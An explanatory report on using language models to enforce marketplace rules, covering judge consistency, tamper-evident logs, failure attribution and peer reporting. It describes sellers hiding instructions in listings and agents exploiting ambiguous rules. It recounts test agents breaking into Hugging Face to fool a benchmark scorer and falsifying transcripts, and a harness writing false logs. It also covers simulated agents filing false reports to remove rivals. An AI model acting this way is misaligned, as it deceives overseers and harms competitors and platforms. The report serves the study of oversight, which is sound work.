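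A second option is *policy-as-prompt*, in which the marketplace includes the policy itself in its instructions to a language model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the input as a task instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the output as an estimate of the probability that the content violates the policy. For the shop's listing, the model might return 0.6 and explain that most buyers would take "best price" to mean the cheapest on the site. The marketplace can change its policy by editing a sentence, whereas an older classifier would need new training data. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) emphasises this advantage.

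But the model has chosen one of three reasonable readings, and a slightly different prompt might have led it to another. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness. A model gives its developer's instructions priority over those of the company using it, so they can override what the marketplace thinks is a hard rule. A seller can also hide instructions to the model in the listing.

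Some developers train models specifically for this job. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns to interpret whatever policy it receives rather than memorise one. Across seven areas of harm, it matched or beat the accuracy of frontier models about a hundred times its size, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy as input. In its technical report on the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations*, OpenAI (2025) describes a test in which the model had to apply several policies at once and scored only if it got every one right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. Because a single error fails the whole item, accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly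 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 47%.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model uses too much computing power to run easily on everything a platform publishes. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the model should assess. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for platforms that lack enough examples to train a classifier, and for cases where explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly. Misleading claims fit these criteria fairly well.

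The marketplace could instead give the enforcer earlier listings, each with its outcome and the reasons for it. The enforcer would then decide a new listing by following the closest match. Suppose a reviewer once allowed "lowest price this season" on a pair of headphones because, with delivery included, no other seller charged less. The battery costs $60 delivered and the rival's costs $64, so the enforcer would allow the shop's claim. Decided cases answer questions that the rule's text leaves open. *Policy-as-Prompt* describes a modest version, a prompt that contains both the policy and examples of content that does and doesn't violate it.

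This approach fails when the enforcer matches a listing to the wrong past case. In another old case, "our best price yet" might have been read as a statement about the seller's own prices, and someone has to decide which case is closer. If an early case was decided wrongly, the mistake spreads to every similar listing. A new marketplace also has no past cases, though appeals will supply some.

Finally, the enforcer can refer a doubtful case to a person. The reviewer should get the listing, the price data and the competing readings, and return a decision with reasons that the enforcer can use next time. Neumann and colleagues go further, arguing that a language model should only assist people who can take responsibility for a decision, because it can't do so itself. In a large marketplace, that would mean either using very many reviewers or enforcing very little. Even occasional referral can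 be too slow. If the reviewer answers on Friday, most buyers have already seen the claim. The enforcer also refers only the cases it recognises as doubtful, so reviewers never see the ones it confidently misreads.

For the battery, combining methods would work better than using any one alone. Code can look up the prices and check whether the claim is true under each of the three readings. If it is true under all of them, the enforcer can allow it. If the readings give different answers, as they do here, the enforcer should look for a decided case, and ask a person if there isn't one.

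### How consistently models apply a written policy

This matters less if models mostly agree about what a policy requires. Several studies have measured that agreement, which depends heavily on how hard the cases are.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for how its own models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The test used scenarios designed to bring principles into conflict, so ordinary cases should produce more agreement.

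They also found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model under test supplied it. o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found one because leaving out well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. A marketplace enforcer would face the same question with the recalled battery, since every sentence in the listing is true.

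If two models differ only in how strict they are, the marketplace can compensate by moving its threshold. *SpecEval* (2025) found some differences of this kind. Under three companies' rules, gemini-2.0-flash was consistently lenient and gpt-4.1 tended to be strict. But Zhang and colleagues found that the same judge was strict in one context and lenient in another, and moving the threshold can't correct for that.

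Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether a judge's verdict changes when the policy changes only in wording. They took records of agents' behaviour and had each judge model assess them under a base policy, then under rewritten versions. Three people checked that the rewrites kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. Because a model may give different answers to an identical prompt, the researchers also reran the original and subtracted that background rate:

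excess flip rate = (share of verdicts that change after rewording) − (share that change on an identical rerun)

They also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, where verdicts ought to change.

| Judge model | Excess flips, all equivalent rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved to the front | Changes on identical rerun | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
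| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 59.0% |

The first four are small, cheap models that a marketplace would probably run on every listing. For Claude and DeepSeek, the most disruptive change was gathering the exceptions into a section at the start, which didn't alter what the policy allowed. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number or a note about a review committee, also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". Human annotators had disagreed on half of the cases taken from the main benchmark, a far higher share than in the benchmark as a whole. But the effect also appeared among the clear cases alone.

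In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges clearly responded to what a policy means and somewhat to how it is written. Switching to a lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, while no rewording produced more than about 10% excess flips. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic policy changes with "comparable strength".

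The larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped its decisions no more often after rewording than on a plain rerun. The researchers still rate it "Fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent wording, though much of that may be background noise. The noise is still a problem for a seller. Two identical runs of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed about one time in sixteen, so the shop could lose a listing that an identical shop kept.

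### Instructions for interpretation and clearer drafting

Courts have the same trouble with ambiguous statutes and have developed methods to limit it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried two of these methods on language models. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into rules and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

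The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*. If a share p of the judges finds a violation, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). With five judges, the entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The first remedy was to tell every judge how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues wrote twelve instructions based on courts' methods, including one to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and one to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five rules that had split the judges most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when they were given no instruction. But an instruction that helped with one rule often did little for another. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, which in the marketplace would mean flagging more sellers.

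The second remedy was to redraft the rule. A model proposed new versions, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement and, according to most of their human annotators, didn't change the meaning much. "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" became "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. These numbers come from a single model following the twelve instructions, so they don't show that different models would agree as closely.

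Redrafting can also change what a rule requires. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revised version only forbade promoting or condoning them, so a response that says nothing about torture now complies. The marketplace would be tempted to redraft its price rule in the same way. It could write, "A seller may call a price the best this week only if no other seller on this site has charged less, including delivery, in the past seven days." Nearly every judge would agree on how to apply that rule, but it would also forbid the shop to tell its regular customers, truthfully, that its own price has come down. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches the rule-maker's intent.

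### Sellers that look for favourable readings

The shop's agent has an interest in how the enforcer reads the rule. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request. The models selectively misunderstood the request to serve that goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible while appearing to comply. An agent told to sell batteries and obey the marketplace's rules has a similar conflict, so we can expect it to notice that "best price" might refer only to the shop's own prices.

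An agent trying to evade a precise rule can stay just outside its limits. If the rule covers the past seven days, the agent can wait until day eight. A standard has no exact limit to exploit, but the agent can argue about how it applies in every case, and producing arguments takes an agent very little effort.

The agent can also exploit inconsistent decisions. Suppose the marketplace offers free checks before publication, and a borderline listing has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, an agent that submits the listing twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one pass. To prevent this, the marketplace can store the first answer and apply it to near-copies. It can also add a clause to the policy under which a claim that misleads buyers breaks the rule even if it is true on one reading. Applying that clause requires considering the rule's purpose, as Fuller wanted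 judges to do, and brings back some of the uncertainty that precise drafting was meant to remove.

### Model updates and the last word on meaning

The enforcer's interpretation of a rule may also change when the marketplace replaces its model with a newer one, even if the rule's text stays the same. Weng and colleagues found that pairs of judge models agreed on between 63% and 88% of identical cases, and that rewording flipped different models' verdicts on mostly different cases. Those models came from different companies, and successive versions from one company may agree more often. Even so, a marketplace that swapped models without checking could reverse many of its borderline decisions at once.

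The marketplace can check a new model by keeping a few thousand decided cases and running the model on them before the switch. A person should look at every verdict that changes. Some of the changes will be improvements, and the marketplace should announce those as policy changes and not penalise sellers for claims that the old model had cleared. Without a check like this, the company that trains the model partly decides what the marketplace's rules mean. Neumann and colleagues worry about a slower version of this, in which communities rewrite their guidelines to suit what a model can apply, and the people who used to argue over hard cases lose the skill.

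The rule-maker is the obvious choice to have the final say on what a rule means, because it wrote the rule, answers to the sellers who accepted its terms, and can publish a clarification. But it shouldn't be able to clarify a rule after the fact to win a particular case. He and colleagues note that legal systems separate these roles. Legislatures and agencies write and refine rules, while courts interpret them and follow their own earlier decisions. Courts can also refuse to enforce a law too vague to guide conduct. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise treats precedent and settled methods of interpretation as partial solutions to the ambiguity of law. The marketplace could treat vague rules in a similar way. If reasonable readings of "best price" conflict and the marketplace has never published its own, the enforcer would order the shop to reword the claim but impose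 no penalty, and the next seller would have notice.

This division works only if the enforcer's readings stay provisional. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents may come to produce and enforce law as well as obey it, and so shape the rules that bind them. An enforcer that writes its own interpretive guidance and then follows it as precedent is already making law to a small extent. A person at the marketplace should therefore approve each new reading before it binds other sellers.

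### Agents that follow the law of their own accord

The marketplace would need less enforcement if sellers' agents tried to obey the rules without being watched. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) argues that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws. Such agents would serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human employees do. Holding the principal liable afterwards is a weak deterrent in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

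Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few specific laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary, since a model can read a statute, look up how courts have applied it, and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. Such an agent would refuse to make up a battery's capacity even if its owner asked it to, so the enforcer would have no lie to detect. The marketplace admits agents that other people built, so the enforcer can't count on all of them behaving this way, but each one that does would reduce the enforcer's work.

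Disputes about meaning would remain. The shop's agent might sincerely take "best price this week" to cover only the shop's own prices, while the enforcer takes it to cover the whole marketplace. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) criticises the idea on similar grounds, arguing that it leaves open whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Following the letter leaves room for loopholes, while following the spirit requires the agent to infer what a law is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that following the law was supposed to avoid. A law-abiding agent would probably ask the marketplace before posting and accept the answer, so the dispute would be short, but the marketplace would still have to decide what "best price" means.

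## Logs and transcripts as evidence

Suppose a buyer asks whether a battery will survive rain, and the shop's AI agent replies that it is waterproof to ten metres. The manufacturer's data sheet rates it only as splash-proof. The rule "No misleading product claims" clearly covers this reply, but the shop's owner says the agent checked the data sheet first and the sheet was wrong that day. The owner sends a log as proof. How far the enforcer should trust the log depends mostly on who wrote it.

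An enforcer can observe an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning text and effects on outside systems. A *tool call* is a request from the model for other software to do something, such as fetch a data sheet or change a price. *Reasoning text* is what many models write while working out what to do. The program that runs the model, called its *harness*, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log.

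| Evidence | Who writes the record | Who could alter it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The platform that delivers them, and the harness | The platform or the operator, each for its own copy | What the agent told someone, and when |
| Tool calls | The harness | The operator, or an agent that has broken out of its restrictions | What the agent asked for and received, if the harness is honest |
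| Reasoning text | The model writes it, and the harness or the model's provider stores it | The operator or the provider | What the agent wrote about its aims, which may reveal a plan |
| Effects on outside systems | The system the agent acted on | Whoever runs that system or breaks into it | That a change took place and which account made it, but seldom why |

The marketplace delivered the reply about the battery, so it has its own copy, and the shop doesn't dispute it. The dispute is about the tool call. The shop's log shows that the agent requested the data sheet at 14:02 and received "waterproof to 10 m", but the shop's software wrote that log.

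### Hash chains

The shop might have edited its log after the complaint arrived. A *tamper-evident* log makes such edits visible by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

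*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design. Each entry has a number and contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software calculates the new entry's hash from all of this:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Suppose entry 42 records the text of the data sheet, and a week later the shop changes "splash-proof" to "waterproof" in that entry. Anyone who recalculates the entry's hash will find that it doesn't match the stored one. If the shop replaces the stored hash too, entry 43 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old one. The shop could hide the change by recalculating the hash of every later entry, which takes a computer only moments. It could also delete the newest entries, leaving a shorter chain that still passes the check.

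To prevent this, the shop's software can deposit its latest hash with an outsider. If the marketplace receives a hash every hour, the shop can't change anything older than the last deposit without creating a mismatch. The shop doesn't have to reveal the log itself until there is a dispute. An *append-only* log, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones, offers less protection if the shop runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders then still have to trust the operator.

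Another protection is a hash that requires a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 100 trials each of five kinds of alteration to a log protected this way, including deleting and reordering entries. The check detected all 500 alterations. Whoever has the key can still rewrite the log undetected, so neither the agent nor its operator should have it.

Most of this cryptography is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a related design.

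A hash chain with outside deposits proves that nobody changed an entry after the deposit, but not that the entry was true when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a programming assistant, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

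A hash chain does not prove that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its design goals. Gaps can appear even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from this or one other kind of rejection in 19 of 28 runs, although every record looked complete.

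Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked three language models and a panel of people which records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. The panel, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records. Yet in 74% to 91% of runs, the three models correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on. A model can therefore describe a log's contents accurately without being able to tell whether the log is true.

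### Records that the agent did not write

Comparing two records detects alterations much better than studying one. Any harness has to call a model and act on some environment, so Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger at both points, where the harness couldn't change it. They then checked the harness's record against the ledger for omissions (entries only in the ledger) and for inventions or rewrites (entries only in the record). In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

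In the hardest experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed, and wrote the same false result in its own record. The log of traffic between the harness and the model then contained the false result too. But the ledger also recorded how each process on the computer had ended, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a software test had failed.

This is why a record kept by the system the agent acted on is stronger evidence than the agent's own record. The system creates the record as it carries out the action, and the agent usually has no permission to change it. In the battery dispute, the manufacturer's web server keeps a log of requests. If the server sent the shop's agent a page at 14:02 that said "splash-proof", the shop's log is false. The manufacturer has a reason to deny publishing an error, so the enforcer might also look for a copy of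 the page in a web archive.

The marketplace can't install a ledger on the shop's computers, but the shop's language model provider may have a copy of the shop's exchanges with the model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

Records from different systems can also leave a question open. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in a chat window, and the mail server shows that it was sent. But the authorisation server, which should have issued a permission for the email, has no record of one. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would require records of every such email. For another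 email, the authorisation server has lost the relevant hour of its log, and Zhao and colleagues treat that case as undecidable.

An enforcer needs this third verdict too, but if a missing log always protects the operator, operators have a reason to lose logs. The marketplace could require sellers to keep logs and treat a missing one as a separate, smaller violation. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

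### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

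OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

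The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, but the belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but more skilful falsifications would be harder to find, so the true share may be higher. They found no agent that had deleted earlier entries from its transcript, though they couldn't rule it out.

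The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could have missed agents that coordinated with others but took no part in the break-in. By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including those from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Most were very long, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board and interviewed nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

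To test whether the data was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check worked because the messages were stored separately from the transcripts, much like Dai and colleagues' ledger. The remaining gaps were harder to measure. Most transcripts lacked some activity, individual actions had no timestamps, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

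OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning for intellectual property reasons, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

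No team could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. In their limitations section, the investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Its summaries may therefore have made the agents' deception look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. The analysts also made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice.

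The AI analysts might also have lied. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team didn't think the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm it. Whether a model is lenient towards copies of itself is a separate question. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the investigators couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

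Any enforcer with more transcripts than people can read faces the same trade-off. It can reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company and by checking a random sample by hand. It can also require analysts to quote the passages they rely on, and use a simple program to check that each quotation appears in the transcript. In Dai and colleagues' tests, between 4% and 15% of the passages that models cited didn't exist in the material.

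### Reasoning text

An agent's reasoning text sometimes shows whether it broke a rule deliberately, which is often unclear from its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. In every case the investigators saw of agents wanting to falsify records, the written motive was to fool the automated scorer, not people. In the marketplace, if the shop's agent had written, "The sheet says splash-proof, but waterproof will sell better," the transcript would show that its apparent mistake was a lie.

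The agents that planned to tamper with their records didn't seem to plan to change their written reasoning, even though a scorer with full access to a transcript could have read it. This suggests that reasoning text can be candid even when an agent is trying to deceive someone. But the evidence is limited because the investigators could only see plans that the agents wrote down. A model's written reasoning need not include what actually drives its decision, and a model that expects an enforcer to read its reasoning may learn to leave out anything incriminating.

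An enforcer should therefore give more weight to reasoning that incriminates an agent than to reasoning that excuses it. An agent has little to gain from a false admission, but it can easily write "I should make sure this claim is accurate" without meaning it. Giving excuses less weight may also protect against the bias of the AI analysts, since a reader who adopts an agent's viewpoint will tend to accept its excuses. An admission is weaker evidence when somebody else gains from it. For example, the shop might edit a sub-agent's reasoning to shift the blame onto the company that runs the sub-agent.

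The marketplace often won't have a model's reasoning text, because the operator or the model's provider stores it. The marketplace could require sellers to hand over the text in a dispute. But if admissions in the text regularly led to fines, sellers would prefer models that write out less of their reasoning.

### Which agent caused the violation

Suppose three agents produced the claim about the battery. A research agent fetched the data sheet, a copywriting agent changed "splash-proof" to "waterproof to ten metres", and the shop's selling agent, which had instructions to check every claim, sent it to the buyer. The marketplace can fine the shop without knowing which agent was at fault, but it needs to know that to suspend the right one. The shop also needs to know if it wants to recover the fine from another company.

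Researchers study a similar problem called *failure attribution*, which means using the transcript of a failed task to identify the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. The main test sets are Who&When, with 184 failures that arose naturally; TraceElephant, with about 220; and Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failures caused by planted errors. For Who&When Pro, researchers replayed successful runs up to some point and then planted an error, so they knew exactly where it was.

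| Test set | Failures | Method tested by | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Planted | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 text runs | Planted | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |

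The scores come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026), *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li et al., 2026) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026). Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent usually acts many times, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong action.

Duan and colleagues' method ranks steps by their words and character fragments, without using a language model. It finds nine in ten planted errors but only about one in four natural ones. This may be partly because planted errors leave recognisable wording behind. The method also had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which probably explains part of the gap. The scores on natural failures are still a better guide for an enforcer.

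Natural failures are hard to trace partly because later symptoms can be easier to notice than the original error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plausible but incorrect tool argument that leads to error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify the last retry as the error. The paper's method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on, and it reached 36% and 23% step accuracy on two parts of TraceElephant. Long records make the search harder. Runs in the LongRCA test set average 156 steps, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), and messages from different agents' work are mixed together.

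Missing information reduces accuracy even more. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the agents' outputs, one method's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. A marketplace that sees only the messages reaching its site usually lacks the same information. Human annotators also disagree at times. Those who labelled TraceElephant independently reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

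These benchmarks cover failed tasks, not broken rules. An enforcer's job is easier in some ways, since it can search the transcripts for the first appearance of "waterproof", but a rule-breaking agent may try to hide what it did.

Some of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the battery case, the copywriting agent made that error. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the error and didn't, and here that would be the selling agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges the assumption that each failure has a single right answer.

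*AUDITA* (2026) makes a similar objection and measures shared responsibility instead. An agent shares responsibility with the agent that made the error if it had a duty to check the work and checking would have prevented the harm. By this standard, naming one culprit leaves out another cause in almost every incident tested. A language model asked to judge whole transcripts had an average error of 0.589 in assigning responsibility, compared with 0.170 for Audita's full method. The comparison is biased towards Audita, because Audita had access to the correct answer to each task and uses the same idea of duty as the standard that scored it.

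That standard builds on a measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which handles cases where no single agent made the difference. Suppose the marketplace gives a "top rated" badge to any product with two good reviews, and three agents each post a fake one. Removing any one review would leave the badge in place, so no single review is decisive. Chockler and Halpern set an agent's responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that agent's action decisive. Here k is 1, because removing one other review would make the remaining two essential, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. If only two agents had posted reviews, k would be 0 and each agent's responsibility would be 1.

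The measure needs a reliable account of who did what, and someone has to decide which agents had a duty to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some outcomes still have no single point of failure, because they arise from behaviour that no agent shows on its own. In those cases, the marketplace may have to change how its agents interact instead of penalising one of them.

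## Reports filed by other agents

Logs and transcripts help only if the enforcer knows which ones to read. Suppose the marketplace has 20,000 selling agents, each with 500 buyer conversations a day. Having a language model read all ten million conversations would cost $10,000 a day, even at a tenth of a cent each. The model would also miss false claims that sound reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the product. A rival that sells the same battery knows that it is only splash-proof, and a buyer may have told the rival what the shop's agent promised. The marketplace can therefore invite peer reports and focus on the reported cases.

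A rival gains from a successful report even if the report is false, and filing a false report takes only one message. If ten sellers share the demand for a battery equally and the enforcer suspends one of them, the other nine each sell about 11% more.

### Three simulated environments

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how language-model agents use a reporting system. They built three environments in which agents compete under written rules and can report one another. An agent that the enforcer removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

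In the social media environment, each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. The rules come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid deceptive claims, so this environment is the closest to the marketplace. In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer, under rules adapted from OpenAI's policies. In the fishing environment, agents share a lake of up to 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 fish a round before the remaining stock regrows. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and no agent earns anything more. The fishing rules, adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, require sustainable catches.

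Each run lasted 15 rounds, with half the agents good and half bad. The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents, and fishing had 4 to 20. Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with eight random seeds.

They made the bad agents in two ways. One was *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the three environments. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The good agents were the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code.

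The other way was to give the model a hostile prompt. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs but didn't mention reports. A second hinted that the rules might offer a way to remove competitors, and a third told the agent to use reports to remove them. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt.

Ye and Steinhardt had another language model, gpt-5-mini, judge whether each agent's output broke the rules. They counted a report as accurate if gpt-5-mini had flagged the reported agent, and as false otherwise.

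### False reports that nobody asked for

The first enforcer removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents exploited this. Their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. One bad agent wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The enforcer removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

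The agents had some encouragement to report. All of them, good and bad, had read that a report could get its target banned. Agents in pilot runs of the chatbot environment reported very little, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to each round to think about improving their place on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning both together may have suggested filing false reports to climb the leaderboard. But the good agents read the same reminder and still filed few false reports, and the social media environment had no leaderboard.

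In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offenders. In the other two environments, a selfish agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. Random reports are more often accurate when more agents break the rules, but this doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between fishing and the chatbot environment, because gpt-5-mini flagged about 55% of the agents in fishing and 56% in the chatbot environment.

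Agents with hostile prompts were less selective about whom they reported. Even the mildest of these prompts produced many false reports in the fishing scenario, and those reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

Sellers in the marketplace are in much the same position as the advertisers. The shop gains if a rival battery seller disappears, whether or not that rival is honest, so the marketplace should expect false reports even if no operator tells its agent to file them.

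### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The one that removes every reported agent is called Naive.

Checked adds a *verifier*, a very small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that reads the rules, the target's visible actions over the last three rounds, and the reporter's stated reason. It scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1, and the enforcer removes the target only if the score is 1. This filters out many false reports, but the verifier has to run on every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another one next round.

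Backfire removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This makes false reports risky to file, but it punishes one honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. If the verifier has accepted v of them and rejected f, then

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

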